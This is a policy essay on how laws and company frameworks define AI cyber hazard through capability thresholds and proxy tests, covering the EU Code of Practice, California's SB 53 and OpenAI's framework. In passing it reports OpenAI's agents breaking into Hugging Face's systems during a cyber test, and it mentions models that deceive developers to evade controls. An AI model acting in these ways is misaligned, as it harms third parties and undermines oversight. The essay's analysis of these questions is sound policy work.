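# Measurable definitions of AI cyber hazard: enforcement, legal clarity and what the tests miss

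## What a cyber hazard definition does and why measurability is disputed

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Companies and governments have begun to attach special duties to models that could enable serious cyberattacks. A hazard definition states when a model is dangerous enough to trigger duties such as stronger safeguards, restricted access, a delayed release or a halt to development.

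People disagree about whether to define AI cyber hazard by tasks that a tester can run. Supporters want outsiders to be able to check the result. Critics expect such a definition to be shaped by what is easy to measure, and so to understate the danger.

### Who writes the definitions, and what follows from them

Much of the wording in use comes from AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry's own body, sets out the wording six companies used in January 2026. Most of them use a capability threshold, a level of ability stated in advance at which stronger safeguards apply. Their wording varies a good deal in how specific it is. Meta's first cyber level is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. Google DeepMind's is a model that gives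 "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, where uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model's help.

Legislators tend to write in more general terms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but is vague about what that means in practice, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice filled part of the gap in July 2025, among other things by calling for risk tiers that are measurable and fixed in advance. METR, a non-profit that tests models, offers companies template wording for such tiers. Other governments are at an earlier stage. Australia announced binding duties for frontier AI companies in November 2026 with the definitions and thresholds still to come, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary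 by the law firm Piper Alderman.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds that determine when safeguards are required. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can turn zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. At that level, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI committed in 2025 to halt further development until it had specified them.

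On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. The framework's wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its agents broke into another firm's systems during a cyber test.

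A definition can change behaviour before it has legal force. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive ability.

### From a harm to a score

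Testers cannot release a model and count the damage it does, so the people who write and apply hazard definitions measure hazard indirectly. They begin with a harm, name an ability that could cause it, choose a task that stands in for that ability, and score the model's performance on the task.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, contains the whole chain from harm to score. The harm is a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident. The abilities are divided into three cyber tiers, the highest of which repeats the Critical wording. The tasks are automated proxy tests, which testers can score and which stand in for real-world abilities that they cannot test directly. The threshold score, chosen beforehand, is the level at which OpenAI considers that a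 model may have entered a new tier.

A common proxy test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string of text. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the string or doesn't. OpenAI's models' scores on one such exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.

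A cyber range is more elaborate. It is a simulated computer network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute moved from adapting public capture-the-flag challenges to building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the challenges lacked realism and complexity, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do.

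An invented example shows how the chain can fail. A legislator fears an attack that leaves a city without running water for a week. Her advisers decide that the dangerous ability is breaking into a water company's control network unaided. They write ten capture-the-flag challenges around a simulated pump controller and set the pass mark at six. A model solves four, so no duties apply to it.

- **Harm to ability.** The attack that comes starts with a telephone call, in which somebody talks an engineer into revealing a password. The advisers tested for technical break-ins when the ability that mattered was persuasion.
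- **Ability to task.** Each puzzle guarantees that there is a flaw to find, and nobody is watching. A real intruder has to work out which machine is worth attacking, link several steps together and stay hidden from the staff. Four out of ten says little about that, and neither would nine out of ten.
- **Task to score.** The testers allowed one attempt per puzzle and supplied no debugging tools. With twenty attempts and better tools the model would have solved eight. The error could also run the other way, if the model had met published solutions to three of its four solved puzzles in training.

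The link between ability and task is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives the example of a model that passes the bar exam, a task that is not part of lawyers' daily work.

A model's score on a task depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers spend on tools, prompts, attempts and training to bring out its full ability. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. It also uses some proxies as rule-out tests, where failing is evidence that a model lacks an ability but passing does not prove that it has it. These two positions are slightly in tension, because a failure can rule out only the abilities that the elicitation was good enough to reveal.

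OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that contamination, meaning test material in the training data, may have inflated the score, so it built a new test from 20 severe flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and built working attacks from them. Each new test came closer to measuring the ability named in the definition, but was also harder for an outsider to repeat.

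### The case for a line that people can test

To enforce a duty against a company, a regulator has to show that the duty applied. Suppose the definition depends on whether a model gives attackers "significant" help. If the company says that in its judgment the help was not significant, the regulator can only respond with its own judgment. If the definition instead uses a task with a pass mark, both can argue from the result, and a third party can run the task again.

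One worry is that vague terms let each developer grade itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, acknowledges that terms like "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that this subjectivity may make companies harder to compare. In 2025, CSET cited assessments that found acceptable levels of risk were almost never defined. Companies could then wait until a release decision to choose how much risk to impose on everyone else, when they have a commercial interest in the answer. Setting a limit in advance, with a test for it, removes much of that freedom.

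Openness also matters. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) asks that the design, scoring and difficulty of tests be clear and ideally open to inspection, so that other people can compare and improve them, which they cannot do with an impression formed inside a company.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) argues that well-chosen challenges include flaws from real software, and that a suitable series of them can imitate the linked steps of a real intrusion. Supporters can make this argument without claiming that a challenge is equivalent to an attack. Tests also give warning before anyone is hurt, which a count of incidents cannot do. On this view, requiring every developer to run a crude test protects people better than a careful definition that nobody can apply.

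### The case against it

Opponents can accept nearly all of this and still object to where the definition draws the line. Their concern is the streetlight effect, which means looking where measurement is easy instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. The attack skills that are easy to score have a stated goal and an automatic check. Persuading an employee, staying hidden for months and adapting to a defender who fights back are much harder to score. A definition built on the easy skills therefore rests on a biased sample of what attackers do, and adding more tests of the same kind enlarges the sample without reducing the bias.

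Some test developers share part of this concern. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that task-based tests are very useful but insufficient, because an offensive operation often takes more than a single task.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) take the objection further in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that a risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad it will be. A capability test identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on what it saves them, how far it lets them scale, how much skill it requires and whether it helps them evade defences, most of which a model's score doesn't measure.

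The demand for measurability can also affect which dangers get a threshold at all. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. In 2025 long-range autonomy did not qualify, so it had no threshold of its own, even though it is close to the centre of what people fear. OpenAI describes it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction and with social engineering where needed. OpenAI's stated reason for excluding it was that its threat models were immature. The company partly covers the gap by requiring an extra safeguards report on misalignment once a model reaches High in a tracked area.

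Tests may not always understate what a model can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that training favours skills that are relatively easy to validate, such as coding. These skills are often easy to test too, and if models improve fastest at what testers score, a high score could overstate how well a model would manage an entire attack. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says that an agent can excel at a test without the underlying ability, or fail it for some incidental reason.

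### Precise, measurable and valid

Some of the dispute comes from confusing three properties of a definition. A definition is precise if two careful readers would agree on what it covers. It is measurable if a tester can find out, before any harm occurs, whether a model meets it. It is valid if the models that meet it are the dangerous ones. Actual definitions differ in which of these properties they have.

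| Wording | Precise? | Measurable before release? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ operations (the EU's line for systemic risk) | Yes | Yes | Weakly; more compute does not always mean more risk |
| Material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of loss in one incident (OpenAI) | The figures are; "material" is not | No | Yes, since it names the harm itself |
| Zero-day attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help (OpenAI's Critical) | No; "many" and "hardened" have no agreed meaning | Partly, through expert trials | Plausibly |
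| Six of ten water-company puzzles (invented) | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because the evidence has to come from outside the test. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) calls for studies that compare scores with real-world professional results. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) defines "cyber-capable" by tasks, such as finding flaws and moving between machines in a network, and, unusually, states that these measures do not estimate the probability of a real incident.

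When these properties are considered separately, the best argument on each side does not refute the other. Enforcement needs a measurable line, but a measurable line can still be in the wrong place. The streetlight objection is about validity, and it gives no reason to think that vague wording would do better. A company that has to judge "significant uplift" will probably look at much the same test scores, and fewer people will be able to check how it interpreted them.

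### The drafter's tasks

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) ties the design of a test to a threat model and to the decision that the test informs. For a hazard definition the decision is whether duties apply, so the drafter's work starts there:

1. Decide how exact the law needs the definition to be, given the duties and penalties that hang on it.
2. Choose whether the definition names a harm, an ability or a test result.
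3. Set a pass mark that different testers would reach with the same model.
4. Make the results auditable, and comparable between developers.
5. Find out how much risk the tests miss.
6. Stop developers from gaming the tests, and replace tests that models have outgrown.
7. Join the fixed test to human judgment, and say who may overrule the score and on what evidence.

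## Deciding how exact the law needs the definition to be

The drafter must first decide how much to settle before anyone releases a model. She can write a pass mark into the law, so that developers can find out in advance whether the duties apply. Or she can write something like "a model that gives attackers significant help" and leave a regulator or a court to decide later what that covers. Legal theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard.

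### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

The usual starting point for this choice is *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis by Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever judges the act decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to do the research at the start, but a standard takes more work to apply because each company has to predict what a judge would decide and each judge has to work it out afresh.

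How often people will use the law therefore matters a great deal. It takes less work for the lawmaker to answer a question once if it will come up ten thousand times, but she can reasonably wait to answer one that may never come up.

Suppose the rule costs W more to write than the standard but A less to apply each time. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper overall when n × A is greater than W.

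In an invented example for cyber hazard, designing and validating a good set of tests costs €12 million more than writing a sentence about significant help. Each time someone has to decide whether a model gives significant help, the lawyers and experts on both sides cost €200,000 more than running the tests would. The test-based rule therefore pays for itself after 60 decisions.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, opens with a statement by the independent experts who chaired its drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk obligations under the EU's rules. If each provider releases two models a year, there are 10 to 30 decisions a year, and the tests take between two and six years to pay for themselves. Models might outgrow the tests in 18 months, in which case the rule would cost more than it saves.

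This result could easily change, though, because it depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of companies. The Code calls for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life as well as a full assessment before release. With three decisions per model, 15 providers would recover the cost in eight months, while five would still need two years. The number of companies could also grow. The chairs warned that the EU's training compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones. If the Commission doesn't, the cost argument for a rule gets much stronger.

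Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. The small number of companies does little to weaken this argument. A developer has to plan its security, release and safeguards months ahead, and it will plan better if it knows what the definition covers. If a court decides what the definition means only after a disaster, the developer has already made the choices that the law was supposed to influence. If anyone can download the model's weights, nobody can reverse the release either.

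Having few companies makes the notice problem worse. Standards normally get clearer as courts decide cases and lawyers learn from them. With 15 companies, most of which would rather settle than litigate, courts may decide hardly any cases for years, and "significant help" would stay about as unclear as when the law took effect.

A capability rule gives less notice than a speed limit. A driver can check the speedometer, but a developer that has read the pass mark still doesn't know whether the model it is about to train will reach it. The Code partly addresses this by asking developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far.

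"Exact" can also mean either that a law is detailed or that its content is settled in advance. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats these as separate questions. The EU's compute line is a crude rule, since it fixes a single number in advance. A list of twelve factors for a court to weigh afterwards would be a detailed standard. So the length of a definition doesn't determine whether it gives people notice of what the law covers.

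### Fair notice, and why principles may give more of it

Fairness is another reason to give advance notice, because people should not be punished under a law whose meaning they could not have known. In the United States, the vagueness doctrine, based on the constitutional guarantee of due process, lets courts strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning or officials can enforce it however they please. Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to criminal laws than to civil penalties on businesses, which can take legal advice. EU courts apply a principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to tell what a law obliges them to do. They apply it more strictly when the law can cost people money.

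The two traditions differ in how much doubt their lawyers expect. *Legal Certainty* (2007), which compares them, describes American lawyers as resigned to a high level of legal indeterminacy. But neither tradition requires a numerical score. Words like "significant" and "reasonable" are common in law, and a large AI developer with its own security researchers and lawyers would have trouble persuading a judge that it had no idea what "significant help with a cyberattack" might include. Fair notice is a reason not to impose large fines on the basis of vague words alone, but it doesn't show that a hazard definition has to be a test.

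John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, goes further and disputes that rules are more certain than principles. In *Making tax law more certain*, he accepts that rules give certainty in simple and stable fields. For complex and changing ones, he proposes that the legislature start with broad, binding principles, such as a general ban on tax avoidance, and then add detailed rules to help people apply them. If a rule conflicted with a principle, the principle would override it.

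A broad principle can be more certain than a detailed rule. In tax, for example, an adviser finds a gap in the rules, the legislature adds a rule to close it, and the adviser finds another gap. After enough rounds, nobody can be sure how all the rules fit together. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* makes the related point that, beyond a certain level, extra complexity makes legal requirements less certain.

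Cyber hazard is a complex and changing field. The invented law from the previous section treats a model as dangerous if it solves six of ten water-company puzzles. Suppose a developer has a model that solves five, and its own staff have watched the model break into a practice copy of a real water company. Under that rule, the developer has no duties. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the law would begin with a principle, for instance that nobody may release a model that could seriously help an attack on critical systems unless they have adequate safeguards. The puzzles would help people apply the principle, but a score of five would not be a defence. The developer would have little doubt about what the law required.

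That example is easy. In harder cases, Braithwaite's argument depends on the people applying the principle. If two regulators would read "seriously help" differently, making the phrase binding doesn't help anyone predict the outcome. Tax authorities have dealt with avoidance for generations, but nobody has comparable experience with AI cyber hazard. The small number of companies helps a little, since one office can talk regularly with 15 developers and reach a shared understanding of the words with them. That takes expert staff. The Code's chairs backed a proposal to enlarge the EU AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and said its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. Kaplow's point about the cost of applying standards therefore raises the question of the regulator's budget.

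Braithwaite therefore gives a good reason for the law not to rely on a test score alone, but a much weaker one for having no test, since his own scheme keeps detailed rules to help apply the principle.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

A developer that signs the Code to comply with the AI Act must assess four named risks, including cyber offence. The definition of that risk, in Appendix 1.4, is a standard. It covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. A model can create the risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors or by significantly increasing their potential impact. The examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

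The drafters did not define "significantly", "large-scale" or "sophisticated", but they said people should settle doubts by reading the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. They also defined "including" to introduce a minimum rather than a complete list, so a developer can't argue that a new kind of attack falls outside the definition just because the drafters didn't mention it.

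Measure 4.1 turns this standard into something closer to a rule, but leaves the developer to write it. Each signatory has to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk against which it will judge its models. The tiers have to meet three conditions:

- The developer defines them in terms of what the model can do. It may add other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk.
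- They are measurable.
- At least one tier is still above the model.

Under the Code, signatories can use another criterion for most risks if tiers aren't suitable, but not for the four named risks. A signatory therefore cannot decide that cyber offence, one of the four, is too hard to measure and set no tier for it. This rule firmly supports the position of people who want a line that others can test.

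The requirement that one tier still be out of reach matters sooner than the drafters may have expected. Astra has been designated Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber tier, so on a plain reading of Measure 4.1 the company now has to write a tier above it. That will be hard, because the Critical tier already covers working attacks on many hardened systems without human help.

The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable". A strict reader would expect a named test and a pass mark. A lenient reader might accept any tier that an expert panel could apply, and could point to Measure 3.4, which lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". "Completes an attack on a simulated corporate network in at least two of ten attempts" would satisfy both readers, while "Gives substantial help to a moderately skilled attacker" would satisfy only the lenient one, and even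 then it isn't obvious how the experts would agree. The strict reading makes better sense of the text, because the drafters allowed qualitative estimates of risk but added measurability as a separate condition for the tiers.

The Code also covers some of what a fixed test would miss. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look beyond the developer's list of tasks for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. A finding can count even if it doesn't match a tier, because the developer must consider the whole risk analysis when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must also leave a safety margin below the threshold to allow for error.

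This comes fairly close to Braithwaite's scheme. The tiers are the rules, and under the Code's recitals, readers are to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But Braithwaite would let the purpose override a rule that conflicts with it, while the recital only uses the purpose to interpret the rule. If the AI Office thinks a tier is in the wrong place, it has to base its argument on something else, such as the condition that tiers be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

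Fines come from the AI Act, not the Code. Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the Act intentionally or through negligence. A company that departs from the Code can argue that it met the Act's duties in another way, though the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is enough to make the meaning of "measurable" worth arguing about.

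### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 mainly requires transparency. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

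The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, which for cyber means carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

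That condition excludes much of what people usually mean by AI-enabled hacking. Suppose a gang of six uses a model to attack a chain of hospitals. The model finds the flaws and writes the attack code, one gang member approves each step, and 60 patients die. The harm is well above the figure, but the attack probably falls outside the cyber clause because a human supervised all of it. The EU's wording would clearly cover it, because the model lowered the barrier for the gang.

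Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. In July 2025 it had a separate definition of "dangerous capability" that included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The example of the hospital gang would have fitted that definition. By September the legislature had folded the definition into "catastrophic risk" and added the condition about human oversight. The committee's analysis for the September hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the change among several that narrowed the bill in response to opposition. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

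The law as enacted also differs from the July text in two smaller ways. The July text counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped steal $1 million from each of 2,000 small firms over a summer, it would have caused $2 billion of loss in one scheme, but a lawyer could reasonably describe the thefts as 2,000 incidents. The second change lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50, which made the definition stricter on developers.

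The human-oversight condition makes the hazard somewhat easier to test. A tester can leave a model alone in a cyber range and see how far it gets. Measuring how much the same model helps a gang of six requires experiments with people, which are slower and harder to score. Whatever the legislators' reasons were, the narrower clause covers the danger automated tests measure best and leaves out one they measure badly. Critics of measurable definitions expect this pattern, although this definition contains no test.

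SB 53 leaves the thresholds to developers. Each large developer has to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable, and it doesn't set their level. The committee wrote in its summary that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

In July the committee argued that measurable thresholds would let outside experts test models against the same thresholds and check whether developers' reports were accurate. The bill's author agreed to an amendment requiring developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain thresholds, but the enacted law does not include this requirement. Instead, the public learns about a crossing from the summary of risk assessments that a developer publishes when it releases a model, if the developer's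 threshold is clear enough for anyone to tell that the model has crossed it.

The legislature was much more careful about clarity when it decided which companies the law covers. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". It must aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria would also suit a definition of hazard, but the law uses them only to decide who is covered.

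New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its test for harm was narrower than California's. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while California requires a foreseeable and material risk. Neither standard specifies which tests to run. New York finalised the Act in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026.

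### How much exactness each legal function needs

Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers use one definition for several purposes that need different amounts of exactness. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, for example, shapes what a developer must test for, what it must publish, what it must report after an accident and, indirectly, what the state can punish.

| Function | Exactness needed | What goes wrong otherwise |
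|---|---|---|
| Triggering costly duties, such as holding back a release | High | Developers decide at the last moment, when delay is most expensive |
| Triggering cheap duties, such as further testing | Low | A narrow trigger misses the early signs |
| Disclosure | Low for the subject, higher for the results | A narrow subject lets developers leave out what they found elsewhere |
| Proving a breach | Highest | The company says that it used its judgment, and the regulator can't show otherwise |
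| Reporting incidents | Low | People wait for proof of harm while the evidence disappears |

Burdensome duties need an exact trigger because a team judging its own model just before launch is under commercial pressure. A pass mark settles the decision earlier, before the team knows which of its products the mark will delay. If the duty is only to run another round of tests, a mistake does little harm, and a loose trigger such as "reasonable grounds for concern" will do.

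An exact definition can do harm in a disclosure law. If the law required developers to publish only their scores on ten named puzzles, a company that had seen its model persuade an engineer to reveal a password would not have to report it. It's better to require a developer to publish whatever it learns about serious cyber risk, and to set strict rules for how it reports the results, so that readers can tell which tests the developer ran and what the model did.

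The definition needs to be most exact when it is used to prove a breach, because someone may have to pay as a result. A precise capability threshold helps the regulator show that a duty applied, but the duty itself has to be just as clear.

For incident reports, speed matters more than exactness. A company with 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, often won't know yet how much damage there was. The Code's drafters accepted this, stating in the recitals that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing and that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices it. It is better to spend an afternoon on an unnecessary report than to risk missing the first sign of something much worse.

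SB 53's exact figures are most prominent in incident reporting, where they help least. A cyberattack by a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the developer loses control of the model and somebody is hurt. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour and requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous break-in at another company that injures nobody and destroys less than $1 billion of property may well fit none of these categories.

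OpenAI's agents carried out such a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A coalition of state attorneys general then sent OpenAI a letter describing a hacking intrusion that lasted several days (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition's legal grounds included consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Officials could use these old, broad standards at once because nobody had to establish whether the agents had crossed a capability threshold or caused a particular amount of damage.

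### Whether a regulator can enforce a threshold that the developer wrote

Both the EU and California leave developers to write their own thresholds. In Kaplow's terms, this is attractive to the state because the developer does the work of writing the rule and knows the technology better than any legislator, and the rule still exists before the release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them and then have to follow them.

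SB 53 gives that last part legal force. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the Attorney General can sue. The law excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so an honest mistake in following it can still be a violation.

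Whether this works depends on what the developer wrote. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least two of ten attempts under published settings. A model succeeds in three of the ten, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The Attorney General needs only the framework, the test record and the release date to make the case, and a judge can decide it quickly.

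Now suppose the framework promises the same safeguards for any model that gives attackers "meaningful uplift", and the model and test record are unchanged. The company produces a memo in which its safety team considered the three successes and concluded that the uplift wasn't meaningful. The Attorney General can hire experts who disagree, but their disagreement doesn't show that the company broke its promise, because the company promised to apply a judgment and the memo is evidence that it did.

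A company can also avoid violating an exact threshold by changing it. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. So the invented company could replace its pass mark of two successes with one of five before the release without breaking its promise.

Companies' thresholds can become less exact over time. The California committee quoted a 2025 document in which Google defined its critical level for cyber as significant help with high-impact attacks, reducing their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. The factor of ten would be difficult to measure, but it at least gave testers a specific figure to test against. By January 2026, the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected from Google DeepMind referred to "sufficient uplift".

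The first public dispute over a developer's own cyber threshold was about which safeguards the threshold required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI itself had treated as High for cyber. According to Fortune (2026), the group complained that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

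Everyone in this dispute agreed about what the model could do. The threshold had worked, at least in the sense that OpenAI applied it and said so. The disagreement was over which duties followed, and better cyber tests would not have settled it. The timing of OpenAI's clarification also matters, because it came in a document released with the model. If a developer can wait until it has to keep a promise to explain what the promise meant, the public gets little advance notice.

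It is unclear how a Californian court would treat such an ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is an obvious case for reading a safety framework the same way. But a framework isn't a contract, and judges tend to be cautious about imposing penalties based on unclear words. Under SB 53, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but the act contains no rule for construing the frameworks that companies write under it.

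The incentives are a bigger problem than the legal doubts. An exact threshold gives the Attorney General the means to prove a violation, so a company that writes one is more exposed than a competitor that writes a vague one. The law as it stands is therefore easiest to enforce against the developers who took it most seriously. The penalty does little to correct this. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, cites the state's own expert report for the view that transparency alone is insufficient.

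The EU's version is stronger in two respects. The AI Office can object that a tier isn't measurable or appropriate, so it can challenge the commitment itself as well as a failure to keep it. Developers also have less room to loosen a tier shortly before a launch. They must give the Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming any update, along with a log of what they changed and why, and the framework must be in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. A company could still loosen a tier three weeks before a launch, but it would have to explain the change to the Office, which could compare the old and new versions.

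The European condition may also help California, because other developers have the same reason as OpenAI to keep one framework for both sets of rules. If the AI Office insists that cyber tiers be measurable, a company with a single framework will have published a measurable threshold in California too, and the Attorney General can hold the company to it.

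## Choosing whether to name a harm, an ability or a test result

Once the drafter has decided how exact the definition must be, she has to choose what it names. It can name a harm, such as a number of deaths; an ability, meaning what the model could do or help somebody do; or a test result, such as a score on a given set of tasks. Her choice determines what a regulator has to prove and whether the regulator can do so before the model's release.

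### Naming the harm

After an attack, a regulator enforcing a harm definition has to prove how large the loss was and what the model contributed. Deaths can usually be counted, but adding up the cost of a cyberattack can take months, and lost sales are open to dispute. The regulator also has to reconstruct what the attackers did with the model, which by then has been on the market for some time.

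Legislators and companies avoid the delay by naming a risk of harm, which lets the regulator act before release but requires it to prove a forecast. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fully numerical limit: less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million of economic damage per year. There is no long record of AI-enabled attacks from which to calculate that probability, so each side would hire experts to estimate it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes making such estimates with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain facts by probabilities so that new evidence about one updates the estimates of the others. This would show where two experts disagree, but a court would still have to decide which to believe.

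The figures also vary widely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's governance framework uses much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on a draft of the EU Code, describes six cyber scenarios, three of which cause at least $10 billion of damage. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 is commonly thought to have cost about $10 billion, which is ten times the figure in OpenAI's governance framework but a small fraction of the one in its Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

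Financial damage is a poor measure of how serious some attacks are. In another of METR's scenarios, a model steals military and commercial secrets. The immediate damage may be under $10 billion, but the stolen defence technology cost hundreds of billions to develop. A definition that counts actual harm also excludes near misses, such as an attack that an engineer happens to stop at the last minute.

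Harm figures are still useful for deciding which abilities to worry about. OpenAI uses its own figure this way. It tracks an area only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, and then writes thresholds that name abilities.

### Naming the ability

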